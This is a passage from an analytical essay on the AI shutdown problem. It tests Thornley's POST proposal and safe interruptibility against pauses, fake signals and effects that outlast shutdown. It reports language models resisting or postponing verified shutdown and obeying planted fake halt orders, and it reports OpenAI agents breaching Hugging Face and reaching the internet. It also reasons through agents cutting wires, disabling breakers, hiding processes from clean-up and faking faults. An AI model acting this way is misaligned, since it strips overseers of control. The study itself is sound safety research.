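A different definition of shutdown would catch this. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) treats shutdown as entering a state that the agent cannot leave. The paper concedes that an agent could meet this standard while resisting for a time, or while improperly influencing the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. Measuring length by entry into such a state still has an advantage, because an agent that ignores the signal makes its trajectory longer, and a neutral agent won't sacrifice anything to lengthen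 it. But a robot crushed by a lorry has also entered a state it can't leave, so a neutral robot would go back to ignoring traffic. Developers could count only safe, harmless end states, as the paper suggests for a related purpose, but then they would need to define "harmless".

Current AI agents sometimes ignore a signal that they have received and checked. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions and observed how seven language models responded. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask to have the request's digital signature checked to confirm that the trusted operator had sent the request. The 63,000 trials used two standard sets of programming tasks and a collection of real developers' sessions.

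The models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of trials on the two task sets and in 1.4% of trials on the real sessions. In the real sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the check had confirmed the signature. In one trial, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, verified a request but postponed shutdown because it had not yet submitted its finished fix. In most failures on the standard tasks, the model issued its next command without refusing. These are ordinary models, not POST-agents, and the rates are low, but the failures show that agents sometimes keep running after they receive a shutdown signal, even when they have verified who sent it.

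### Blocking and faking

Suppose people will press the button after step one, but the agent can first give up 1 unit to cut the wire between the button and itself. If trajectory length is measured until the agent receives the shutdown signal, cutting the wire changes the length by changing when the signal arrives. The choice has the same form as Allow or Resist, so a neutral agent does not cut the wire.

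If length runs until the press, as in the 2024 essay, the wire makes no difference to length. An agent whose preferences cover later work compares 1 unit with 3, and cuts it. Measuring to the press therefore handles a broken receiver well and a severed wire badly, while measuring to receipt has the opposite pair of properties. (An agent that blocks the signal by accident is a separate problem, since it pays nothing to do so.)

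Fake shutdown signals raise the question of whose signals count. Biyani and colleagues hid an order to halt, supposedly from a human overseer, in files and database results that AI models read while they worked. The models had no way to verify the order. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, xAI's Grok 4.6 for 15, Anthropic's Fable 5 for one, and Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model from Alibaba, for none.

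The models that were least likely to obey fake shutdown requests also often failed to obey genuine ones. On the same kind of task, Qwen failed to comply with 47.5% of genuine requests that came without a signature and Fable 5 with 23%, compared with 4% for Gemini and 7.3% for Grok. When the models could check a signature, Qwen's rate was 11.7% and Fable 5's was zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly worse with the check on these tasks, and 32 fake requests per model is a small sample. But the size of the other changes suggests that much of what looks like resistance is doubt about where a message came from.

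A definition of length has to specify whether fake shutdown signals count. If every message with the right wording counts, a neutral agent won't spend resources protecting itself from impostors, and anyone who learns the wording can switch it off. If only signed messages count, a fake is a form of incapacitation, and the agent will guard against it as the robot guards against cars. The second definition seems clearly better, but it causes a problem when an engineer's key has expired. The agent will then treat the engineer's genuine order as a hazard, along with whatever the engineer tries next.

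Once a message that counts as the signal arrives, even as a false alarm, the trajectory's length is fixed, and every later choice is between trajectories of the same length. A safety drill would have this effect, and so would a signal that the agent sent to itself. If the agent is still running and cares about what happens next, it has the same reason to resist the next stop as it had for buying the backup supply. Developers could restart the count after each false alarm, but they would need a rule for telling which alarms were false, and the agent would have a stake in how they applied it.

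Thornley recommends several independent shutdown mechanisms, so that an agent is very unlikely to block them all by chance. This works only if each mechanism counts as a signal. Suppose a deployment has a stop message, a button and a circuit breaker, but the definition covers only the message and the button. The agent in the power-cut case would leave the message and the button alone and give up as much as 3 units to disable the breaker. People would lose one of their three controls without any change in length, which is what the control test is meant to detect.

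Engineers often build a breaker because the other mechanisms might fail, so leaving it uncovered is a serious omission. *The Law of Stop* (2026) distinguishes AI from ordinary engineered systems by its ability to model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it. A capable agent could therefore be expected to find the uncovered channel.

*Safe AI Evaluation* describes a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular message from the agent, so cutting the agent's power would start the task. The paper recommends disabling the waiting task before stopping the agent, which requires somebody to know that the task exists.

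### How finely to count

Even with a perfect signal, developers must decide how precisely to record its arrival time. Suppose they count length in whole days. An agent that earns 1 unit an hour expects the signal at 9:00 and could delay it until 17:00 the same day. The two trajectories have the same length, so the agent can prefer the later signal, which is worth 8 more units, and will give up anything less than 8 units to get it. It would give up nothing to move the signal from 23:59 to 00:01, because that changes the day and therefore the length.

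An agent can also have an incentive to make the signal arrive earlier. If it loses one unit for every hour it sits idle, it would give up as many as 8 units to receive the signal at 9:00 instead of 17:00.

An agent that earns steadily would give up at most roughly what it earns in one unit of time to delay the signal within that unit. If it earns 1 per hour, the limit is nearly 24 when time is measured in whole days, 1 in hours, and about 0.017 in minutes. As a rule of thumb for developers, the agent won't delay the signal if every way of doing so would lose it more than it can earn in one unit of time. A minute may be fine enough for the billing agent but much too coarse for one that trades shares thousands of times a second.

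The rule fails when a large gain arrives all at once. If a deal worth 500 units closes at 16:00:30 and the signal is due at 16:00:10, an agent that counts in minutes would give up as much as 500 units of value to delay the signal by 20 seconds. Counting in seconds would fix that case, since trajectories ending at those two times would then have different lengths. But whatever fixed unit of time is used, a large gain could still fall within a single unit.

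Measuring length in smaller units has drawbacks, one of which is that it can undermine training. Thornley's method runs the agent through a series of perhaps ten episodes and multiplies its reward by λⁿ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 and *n* is how often the agent has already chosen the same trajectory-length in that series. An agent that always delays shutdown keeps repeating a length and loses reward. But if length is measured in milliseconds, the agent could delay shutdown every time without repeating a length, so *n* would stay at zero and the agent would learn nothing about neutrality.

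Trainers could avoid this by offering only a few exact lengths, as in Thornley's on-screen notices, but they would then have to hope that the training generalized to the lengths in between. Alternatively, they could treat nearby lengths as the same when calculating the reward, but that would again train the agent to count length coarsely.

A finer count also adds comparisons, because Neutrality requires one option to be at least as good as the other at every possible length, and a day has 86,400 seconds. If resisting does better at just one of them, Neutrality no longer determines the choice, and the agent's behaviour depends on the weights in Neutrality+. Most of those seconds also fail the relevance test, since hardly anyone minds whether a billing agent stops at 9:00:00 or 9:00:01.

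### Adding events and training obedience

The obvious way to fix the power-cut case is to count a power cut as a shutdown signal. A neutral agent then compares its options at each trajectory length. If the power goes out after step one, buying the backup supply leaves it one unit worse off. If the power stays on for four steps, it earns 3 with the backup and 4 without. The agent therefore doesn't buy the backup.

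If every loss of power counts as shutdown, the agent also won't buy a backup power supply to protect against storms, even when its users would gladly spend 1 unit to save 3. Whenever developers count another kind of event as shutdown, the agent stops taking care to avoid it, as with the robot that stopped watching for traffic.

If only power cuts made by authorised people counted as ending the trajectory, the agent would still care about storms. But a backup supply bought for storms would also keep the agent running after an operator cut the power, even though the trajectory would have ended under this definition. The fix must therefore also include a physical switch that lets operators turn off the backup supply and that the agent cannot bypass.

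Another way is to send a signal before every deliberate power cut. When someone tells the QNX operating system to shut down the machine, it sends every program a signal meaning that the power is about to go. If that counts as the shutdown signal and the agent doesn't care about anything after it, a backup power supply has no value to the agent when operators cut the power, but is still valuable when a storm does. The weakness is that sending a warning takes time and also gives the agent some time before the cut. In an emergency, when operators most need the power cut to work, they may go straight to the breaker without sending the signal.

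Developers could also leave the definition alone and train the agent to obey. Thornley expects them to try, and argues that even a weak and patchy aversion to resisting shutdown would help, because it makes resistance slightly worse for the agent and so makes ReSIC true in more situations. This argument holds when resistance changes the trajectory length. If the aversion makes resisting 0.1 units worse at every length, and resisting has no other downside, a neutral agent won't resist, however much longer resisting would let it run.

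A weak aversion is much less effective when the trajectory length stays the same. The backup supply leaves the agent 2 units better off, so the aversion has to be worth more than 2 units to stop the purchase. It has to be worth more than 8 to stop a free delay from 9:00 to 17:00 when length is counted in days. In these cases the developers again need a reliable aversion, which Thornley thinks is hard to train and which POST was supposed to make unnecessary.

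One approach is to give obedience absolute priority, so that no amount of task value can outweigh it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* represents each act as a pair, with one part for whether the agent shuts down and one for everything else. It requires that preferences about either part not depend on preferences about the other, so a half-finished task should not affect whether the agent stops.

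Current models don't behave that way. On one of the task sets Biyani and colleagues used, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a session to 1.2% near the end, and more of the models explained that they had nearly finished. Instructions that give shutdown priority can help. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when Schlatter and colleagues told it to allow shutdown even if that interrupted its task, but in only 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

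Giving a shutdown signal absolute priority has a drawback even when it works. *The Law of Stop* points out that it is a solution only if the surrounding infrastructure can cope with the stop and reach a safe state. Stopping an agent partway through converting customer records, for example, would not leave the records in a safe state.

Training can also produce obedience that is slightly wrong. Thornley imagines developers who want an agent to repair a broken shutdown button by connecting ten wires, but training has left the agent satisfied with nine. An agent that wants to keep running has a strong reason to stop at nine. Thornley argues that a neutral agent has no such reason, provided that the real repair takes no more effort, because it doesn't care if shutdown comes earlier. This argument holds if the button sends the shutdown signal. But if the ten wires belong to a circuit breaker that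 the definition leaves out, the agent from the power-cut case earns 4 units with the tenth wire loose and 1 with it connected.

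## Pauses, suspension and permanent termination

If an engineer pauses a billing agent at noon and resumes it at two o'clock, the agent keeps its memory and its place in the task. Whether the pause counts as a shutdown still matters, because the answer can change the trajectory's length.

In this example, an agent earns 1 unit per working step and is certain to shut down after four steps. Its operators plan to pause it for two steps after the first one. The agent can use its first step to prevent the pause, but it gives up 1 unit by doing so. The results below follow from the definitions of POST and Neutrality, but they are not published findings.

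| What length measures | Accept the pause | Pay 1 unit to avoid it | What a neutral agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time until shutdown | ⟨1, 0, 0, 1, shutdown⟩, total 2 | ⟨0, 1, 1, 1, shutdown⟩, total 3 | Avoids the pause |
| Working steps until shutdown | ⟨1, 1, 1, 1, shutdown⟩, total 4 | ⟨0, 1, 1, 1, shutdown⟩, total 3 | Accepts the pause |
| Time until the first pause or shutdown | Total 1 if the pause happens, 4 if it falls through | Total 0 if the pause happens anyway, 3 if it doesn't | Accepts the pause |

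On clock time, the pause uses up two of the four steps the agent has before shutdown. Both options have length 4, so the agent can compare 2 units with the pause to 3 without it, and it avoids the pause. It would give up any amount below 2 units to do so, and this limit rises by 1 unit with every extra step of pause. For this agent, a pause is a form of incapacitation, like the collision and the power cut. One benefit of treating the pause as lost time is that the agent prepares for it. If saving its files takes half a unit and losing them would make its last step worthless, the agent saves them and gets 1.5 units instead of 1.

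Counting only working steps toward trajectory length removes the agent's reason to resist the pause. The agent gets four working steps either way, so giving up a unit to avoid the pause would be a waste. It also accepts the pause if shutdown comes at a fixed time, even though the pause would then cut its working steps from four to two. Giving up the unit would leave it with 1 unit instead of 2 if it works two steps, and 3 instead of 4 if it works four. A neutral agent won't accept less at both lengths just to make the longer trajectory more likely.

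But an agent that counts working steps may want to be paused. Suppose its trajectory lasts four working steps, each worth 1 unit until a faster machine arrives at the fourth timestep and raises the value to 3. If the agent works straight through, it does one step on the new machine and earns 6 units. If it is paused for the second and third timesteps, it does three steps on the new machine and earns 10. The agent can therefore prefer the pause, and would give up almost 4 units to get it. If operators pause agents that report faults, it could report a fault that doesn't exist. It could also arrange to be paused during the week when an auditor is watching. If the agent counted clock time instead, the same pause would lower its total from 6 to 4, so it would have no reason to want one.

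If a pause counts as shutdown, the trajectory ends when the pause begins. Spending 1 unit to avoid the pause leaves the agent with 1 unit less at each possible length, so a neutral agent doesn't spend it. It is less clear how to treat what happens after someone resumes the agent. If this falls outside the trajectory, the agent has no preferences about it. Before the pause, the agent wouldn't spend anything on saving its files, and after the pause it would have no reason to do its job or to allow the next stop. If resumption begins a new trajectory with its own count, the agent works normally again and is neutral about the next stop. But before the pause it cares only about the trajectory it is in, so it still doesn't save its files. An agent that people paused every night would have little reason to do anything whose benefits came the next day.

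### A pause that nobody lifts

Suppose the operators pause the agent after its first step and intend to resume it, but the project loses its funding and they never do. The saved state remains on disk. If every pause counts as a shutdown, the agent shut down after step 1. The other two measures need a further rule to determine when the shutdown occurred.

One possible rule is to count a pause that is never lifted as a shutdown from the moment the pause began. The length of a trajectory then depends on later events. This is not a problem for the theory, since the agent chooses between lotteries anyway, but a trainer could not record the length of a paused run while someone might still resume it.

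Backdating keeps a neutral agent from giving up units to make resumption more likely. Suppose the agent gives up 1 unit to put a reminder in the operators' calendar. It ends up with 0 instead of 1 if nobody resumes it, and on clock time with 1 instead of 2 if somebody does. Backdating is less effective at keeping the agent from avoiding the pause. Let *w* be the weight that Neutrality+ gives to length 1, where the pause happens and nobody lifts it. Accepting the pause is worth *w* + 2(1 − *w*). Trying to avoid it is worth 3(1 − *w*), ignoring the chance that the attempt fails and someone then lifts the pause. The agent therefore tries to avoid the pause whenever *w* is below a half.

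A different rule would date shutdown from the moment the agent can no longer be resumed, for example when somebody deletes its saved state. This matches the ordinary meaning of termination, but if developers keep old weights indefinitely, shutdown may never occur. The rule also gives the agent a very strong reason to resist suspension. Suppose an operator will delete the state in ten years. The agent's trajectory is the same length whether it works for those ten years or lies dormant after the first day, so a neutral agent would give up almost ten years of earnings to avoid the suspension.

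A deadline would limit this. Developers could treat any pause that lasts 30 days as a shutdown and backdate it to the start of the pause. Trainers would then know the trajectory length within a month, and the agent would be neutral about whether anyone resumed it in time. This seems the most workable of the rules, but shorter pauses would still count as lost time on the clock measure, and the agent would still give something up to avoid them. Restarting the agent for one minute on the 29th day would also stop the pause from counting as a shutdown.

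### Agents that learn as if nobody will interrupt them

The best-known theory of repeated temporary stops leaves the measure of length alone and changes what the agent learns from being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring more reward. They asked how to keep such an agent from learning to avoid or seek interruptions. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) treats this as part of the larger problem of building agents that let people correct them.

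"Safely Interruptible Agents" opens with the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, because its designers want it to go outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot earns nothing for that trip. These interruptions become part of the task the robot is learning. Trips outside now earn 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay indoors.

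Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. Their interruption operator turns an ordinary policy π into an interruptible one:

INT(π)(*a* | *h*) = θ·*I*(*h*)·π_INT(*a* | *h*) + (1 − θ·*I*(*h*))·π(*a* | *h*)

Here *h* is the history so far and *a* is an action. *I*(*h*) is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, perhaps because an operator has pressed a button or the robot is close to a cliff. π_INT is the policy that the interruption imposes, such as standing still. θ limits the probability that the interruption takes effect, and it has to approach 1 over time. The agent follows π_INT with probability θ·*I*(*h*) and its own policy otherwise.

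An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, its own policy comes to perform as well as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. Such an agent ends up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each action in each state. After each action, it updates the estimate using the reward received plus the discounted value of the *best* next action. Sarsa is similar but uses the value of the action the agent *actually* takes next. Suppose a robot reaches a doorway where its best next action is worth 10 and standing still is worth 0, and someone makes it stand still. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning credits the step to the doorway with 9 and Sarsa credits it with 0. If this happens often, the Sarsa robot learns to avoid doorways, while the Q-learning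 robot is unaffected.

Orseau and Armstrong use an environment with two states to prove that Sarsa fails. The agent can stay in the first state and earn 0.9 per step, or earn 1 per step by also visiting the second, where interruptions make it lose a reward. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward. Staying is therefore worth 1.8, while visiting the second state is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 if they take effect at least half the time. An agent that takes interruptions into account stays in the first state, where nobody can interrupt it. Safe-Sarsa, a slightly modified version, fixes this by using an action drawn from the agent's own policy, instead of the one the interruption forced on it, when it updates its table.

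The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa assume a finite number of states, bounded rewards, suitable learning rates and endless exploration. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time, which rules out permanent termination because a terminated agent can't return to its earlier states. Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker version of the result to an idealised agent in all computable deterministic environments, where some mistakes may be irreversible. But no computer could run that agent, and the result still concerns its average performance over an endless run.

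The need to explore also limits how reliable the interruptions can be. If people always stopped an agent at the same doorway, it would never find out what was beyond it, so θ has to rise slowly. For the idealised agent, the theorem sets θ at 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1), where *t* is the number of steps so far. If the logarithm is natural, about 7% of interruptions would still fail to take effect after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster.

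They also leave open whether every learning method can be made safe in this way, and give policy search as a doubtful case. Policy search adjusts the agent's behaviour directly instead of keeping a table of values, and most reinforcement learning for language models uses it.

In the four-step example, a safely interruptible agent would compare its options as if no pause were coming. Not paying is worth 4 units and paying is worth 3, so it doesn't pay, even on clock time. But for the same reason, it doesn't save its files. Orseau and Armstrong recognise this problem in their conclusion, where they imagine an agent that people interrupt for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. The agent should accept the interruption and also arrange its work to limit the damage, which they say "may require a completely different solution". Thornley makes a similar objection to other proposals by Armstrong, under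 which agents act as if they were certain not to be shut down. Those agents make long-term investments even when shutdown will almost certainly come first, and have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown command.

Taking a planned pause into account lets an agent prepare for it, but also gives the agent a reason to prevent it.

### What language models take shutdown to mean

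A language model usually learns about a stop from a message and has to infer from the wording what will happen to it. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the shutdown-script experiments. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that these experiments included more than 100,000 trials, with resistance rates of up to 97% even when models had explicit instructions not to interfere. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* gives a lower rate of 72% for Grok 4 with an instruction to comply. Palisade varied the instruction's wording and position, which may explain the difference.

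Palisade also tested whether permanence matters. According to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, models were especially likely to resist shutdown when the warning included the sentence "You will never run again." The researchers suspected that this dramatic wording led models to infer that they were in a fictional scenario. But the models also resisted when the instructions made clear that only their computer environment would be turned off, so a threat of permanent termination may increase resistance but isn't necessary for it. The researchers also suggested that models resist because training rewards them more for finishing tasks than for following instructions carefully.

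Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* supports that explanation. The team used a similar set-up, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each condition 1,000 times. They counted the model as compliant only if it responded to the warning by immediately requesting the next task, which triggered its own shutdown.

| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
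| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction, and the model should keep requesting tasks | 100% |
| The same, and the model itself will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown request comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions, with at least 500 samples. If the models cared about permanent termination for its own sake, they should have resisted in the "wiped and replaced" condition, but none did. However, the models may not have believed the threat. Gemini often speculated that the set-up was a trick or a puzzle.

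Some failures came from misunderstanding what shutting down involved. The team added the instruction to keep requesting tasks because Gemini sometimes issued no command, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. The strict standard counted silence as non-compliance. It also counted saving results and submitting answers early, which were among the most common responses when the model had no advance warning. An operator would want an agent to save its work before a planned pause, but doing so after an order to stop at once is a failure to obey, so a model must be able to distinguish the two instructions.

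A commenter on the post objected that clear instructions don't remove the underlying reasoning, because a model can recognise that avoiding shutdown would help it reach its goal and still give more weight to the instruction. A reply argued that a narrow version of that reasoning, "shutdown would stop me finishing this task", was enough to explain the results without a general drive to keep running. Even a model that reasoned only in this narrow way would resist pauses as well as termination when they came at a bad moment, because either could stop it from finishing its task on time.

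Models also resisted shutdown in replications and in tests of newer models, though less often. In a small replication published on the blog of BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow shutdown. Biyani and colleagues tested newer models and recorded the reasons the models gave for not stopping. Some models treated the order to stop as a deadline. After a warning that it had used 95% of its token budget (the amount of text it may process) and must terminate immediately, Kimi K3 wrote that it had to apply its fix quickly "before running out of budget". When models had no way to verify requests, they failed to comply with this warning more often than with any other request, at rates of 20.6% on one set of tasks and 31.1% on the other.

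In the sessions recorded from real developers, 18.5% of the non-compliant responses that the researchers could classify came from models that agreed to stop but selected "postpone" instead of "terminate". These models stated no objection to stopping and may have been unsure what the options meant. None of the six requests specified whether anyone would resume the model later, so the study can't show whether models treat a pause differently from a termination.

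Other researchers place pauses and terminations in one category from the start. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a shutdown-resistance rubric that covers how a model responds when it learns it will be shut down, deleted, replaced, retired or paused. A model counts as resisting if it pleads, bargains or asks for a backup. Treating a backup request as resistance may be reasonable for deletion, but a model that asks for a backup before a pause may only be trying to make sure it can resume. A developer who trained a model to avoid all the behaviors the rubric lists could discourage this too.

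*Existential Indifference* describes a benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues that targets permanent replacement more precisely. The model judges a software upgrade twice, once as the system in use and once as the candidate replacement. It shows self-preservation if it invents costs of switching in the first role and dismisses the same costs in the second. A comparable test for pauses could hold the task and the length of the interruption constant and vary only whether the model would resume.

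### What OpenAI's pauses covered

Operators also have to decide what they mean by a pause. OpenAI faced this question twice in 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, that July.

OpenAI said it first responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while its largest planned training run remained on hold with no end date. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that the company also stopped inference, the running of already trained models, for work in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. OpenAI later restored a more restricted way of running code. Smaller training runs had also resumed by late August, so "the pause" referred to several stops that differed in scope and duration.

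In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start at 20 September, although NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's internet access to 2 September. Since internal inference also resumed, the pause must have covered some internal use of the models as well as their training.

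While training was paused, OpenAI still ran AI agents, in teams that tried to break out of its restricted environments. They found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The company said it had fixed the flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses in a separate review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

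The length of such a pause depends on what it interrupts. A training run that resumes from saved weights after 11 days has lost 11 days of calendar time but no training steps. If inference stops while an agent is in the middle of a task, the agent may later resume from a saved transcript, or an operator may restart the task with a new instance. In its announcements, OpenAI named kinds of activity but did not say what would happen to individual agents. If a pause covers only work that uses tools, an agent that counts the pause as lost time has a reason to get its own work classified as something else. A broad definition of tool use makes that harder.

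When OpenAI resumed training its frontier models after the September pause, it barred internet access, so the models returned to a more restricted environment. Operators who pause an agent for safety reasons will often restrict it afterwards, and an agent that expects this has a reason to resist even if it loses nothing from the pause itself. In the four-step example, counting only working steps kept the agent from resisting because its prospects after the pause were as good as before. If new restrictions instead halve the value of each later step, accepting the pause yields 1 + (3 × 0.5) = 2.5 units, while avoiding it still yields 3. Both trajectories contain four working steps, so a neutral agent will sacrifice some value to avoid the pause.

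## Effects that continue after shutdown

An agent's work can outlast the agent. The billing agent's conversion script keeps changing records after the developer has deleted the model, and a scheduled payment goes out whether or not the agent that scheduled it is still running. POST sorts trajectories by when shutdown comes, but it leaves open whether the agent's preferences cover what happens afterwards. There are two possibilities:

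- The agent has preferences over truncated trajectories, which end at shutdown, so nothing later counts.
- The agent has preferences over whole histories, which include everything that happens after shutdown. The time of shutdown only determines which histories it can have preferences between.

POST is compatible with both, because it restricts only which pairs the agent can have preferences between.

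A small example shows how much depends on the choice. An agent makes 1 unit of whatever it values at each step, and will shut down after step one or step two. It can instead use step one to set up a process that runs without further attention. The agent then makes nothing at that step, but the process yields 10 units after the agent has shut down.

| What the agent counts | Shutdown after | Don't set up the process | Set up the process |
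|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated trajectory | Step one | 1 | 0 |
| Truncated trajectory | Step two | 2 | 1 |
| Whole history | Step one | 1 | 10 |
| Whole history | Step two | 2 | 11 |

On truncated trajectories, setting up the process wastes a unit at both lengths, so a neutral agent doesn't do it. On whole histories, setting it up is 9 units better at both lengths. Shutdown could come after either step whatever the agent chooses, so the options are same-length lotteries and all the conditions of Neutrality hold. A neutral agent that evaluates whole histories therefore sets up the process, however likely each length is.

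This agent doesn't interfere with the shutdown button, and it stops on time. But people usually press the button to stop some activity, and here the activity continues without the agent.

### Thornley's definition allows both readings

The example is not in Thornley's papers, so it needs checking against the formal definition. For Thornley, two trajectories are the same length if shutdown comes after the same number of timesteps in both. This fixes where shutdown falls in the sequence of states and actions, but doesn't require the sequence to end there. In Thornley's notation, though, each list of paperclips ends with "shutdown". In the 2024 essay, Thornley more clearly excludes later effects by adding up only the utility the agent gets before shutdown. Under that scoring, the agent doesn't set up the process.

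The later paper describes its agents' preferences more loosely. The paperclip agent prefers whichever of two same-length trajectories "results in the creation of more paperclips", which could include paperclips made by a factory that runs for years after the agent shuts down. Even if the sequence ends at shutdown, it includes a state in which the factory is ready to run, and the agent can prefer that state because of what it will lead to. Ending the sequence at shutdown therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent cares only about what happens before then. A commenter on Thornley's 2024 essay imagined such an agent, which cared only about the long-run number of paperclips and compared its options at every possible shutdown time.

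Ordinary training may also push agents towards preferences over whole histories, because users often want results that arrive after an agent has finished. Suppose sending an invoice costs 0.1 units and brings in 5 units one month after shutdown. An agent with truncated preferences doesn't send it. Developers who wanted the invoice sent would probably train the agent to send it, which would teach it to care about what happens after shutdown.

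### Hiding the process

Thornley argues that when neutral agents misbehave, they will usually do so openly. In one example, an agent can secretly or openly build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf. If it builds the robot secretly, there is a 1% chance that people shut the agent down immediately. Building it openly saves the agent half a unit but raises that chance to 99%. A neutral agent builds the robot openly because it won't give up half a unit to avoid being shut down, so people can notice and switch it off.

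This argument fails for effects that come after shutdown. Suppose engineers search for leftover processes after shutdown, and nine times out of ten they find an openly installed process and remove it before it has produced anything. The agent can instead install a hidden version that nobody will find but that yields only 8 units. The open version is worth an expected 1 unit if shutdown comes after step one and 2 if it comes after step two, the same as doing nothing. The hidden version is worth 8 and 9. A neutral agent with whole-history preferences therefore hides the process to avoid the clean-up, even though it has no use for secrecy as a way of avoiding shutdown.

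Thornley's remedy for reckless agents, shutting them down and retraining them, is also less effective here. Retraining can teach the next version to count leftover processes as a drawback at every trajectory length, but it doesn't stop a process that is already running, which the engineers may not know about.

### An agent that counts nothing after shutdown

Truncated preferences remove the motive for setting up the process, but they also remove the agent's reasons to leave things in good order. Suppose a shortcut earns the agent 1 extra unit now and causes 50 units of damage a month after shutdown. If shutdown is certain to come within the week, the shortcut is better at every trajectory length the agent considers possible, and a neutral agent takes it. Similarly, the agent won't give up 0.2 units to finish a half-converted batch of customer records, or to write notes for whoever takes over,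 if all the benefit comes after shutdown.

Uncertainty about the time of shutdown reduces this problem. If the agent might still be running in a month, the damage counts against the shortcut at the longer trajectory lengths, so Neutrality no longer determines the choice. Under Neutrality+, the agent avoids the shortcut if it gives those lengths a combined weight of more than 2%, since 2% of 50 is 1. But this protects people only from harm that arrives while the agent might still be running. For damage that takes decades to appear, the weight could easily be too small.

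An agent with truncated preferences can also leave machines running. Suppose it can give up 1 unit at step one to build a machine that produces 3 units at step two and every step after. Building the machine yields a total of 0 instead of 1 if shutdown comes after step one, and 4 instead of 2 if it comes after step two. With equal weights, a neutral agent that satisfies Neutrality+ builds the machine. It has no reason to give up any units for a way to turn the machine off, because that would be needed only after shutdown.

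*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a problem that could arise if developers keep an AI system in a sealed environment, let it work on scientific questions, and read its answers only after shutting it down. Even if the system has no interest in anything after shutdown, it may believe there is some chance that people are reading its answers before then. It could therefore have a reason to write answers that trick them, and those answers will still be there when people read them later. Truncation prevents this only to the extent that the system is sure no one will read its answers until after shutdown.

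If length is measured only up to the shutdown signal, an agent with truncated preferences places the same value on everything it could do between the signal and its actual stop. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes this indifference from an instruction to do nothing. An agent for which all outcomes are equally good has no defined choice, so its internal systems may continue what they were already doing, and the resulting behaviour "might well be coherent and harmful". A safe shutdown requires preferences that favour harmless behaviour.

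### Plans that people can abort

One remedy is to design the work so that people can call it off. In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines telling an AI system to paint a car pink. It starts by building microscopic machines that copy themselves and do the painting. Pressing a shutdown button stops the AI but may not affect the machines it has already made. An AI with an abort button would have built the machines so that one instruction could make all of them, including the copies, quietly destroy themselves at any time. The aim is for the unfinished plan and the abort procedure together to change the world as little as possible.

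Arbital's *Shutdown problem* describes a basic problem, in which the AI only has to suspend itself to disk without leaving a hidden copy to continue its work, and a harder version, in which it has to safely abort plans in progress. This ordering makes sense because the AI has to prepare for an abort long before anyone asks for one.

Neither version of POST gives the agent a reason to make its plans abortable. In the automatic-process example, suppose the agent can include an off-switch for people to use after it is gone, but doing so reduces the yield from 10 to 9. With whole-history preferences, a neutral agent leaves out the switch, because including it would yield 9 instead of 10 at the shorter length and 10 instead of 11 at the longer. The possibility that someone might use the switch gives the agent further reason to leave it out. With truncated preferences, the agent has no reason to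 set up this process, but it would also leave the switch off the machine in the previous example if adding it left the agent even slightly worse off.

Developers might try to fix this by sorting histories by the time of the abort instruction as well as the time of shutdown. The agent would then be neutral about when the instruction came, but that neutrality wouldn't give it any reason to make the instruction work, and it would still prefer the process without a switch. If the instruction comes before the process has produced anything, a process with a switch yields nothing and one without a switch yields 10. Both histories have the same abort time, so the agent can prefer the one that yields 10.

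So abortability has to be a separate requirement on the agent's plans, imposed either through its preferences at each trajectory length or through the systems it works in. For example, a cloud provider could refuse to run any scheduled job without a named owner and an expiry date. The agent's preferences would then matter less, provided it couldn't bypass the rule.

### Requiring shutdown to change little

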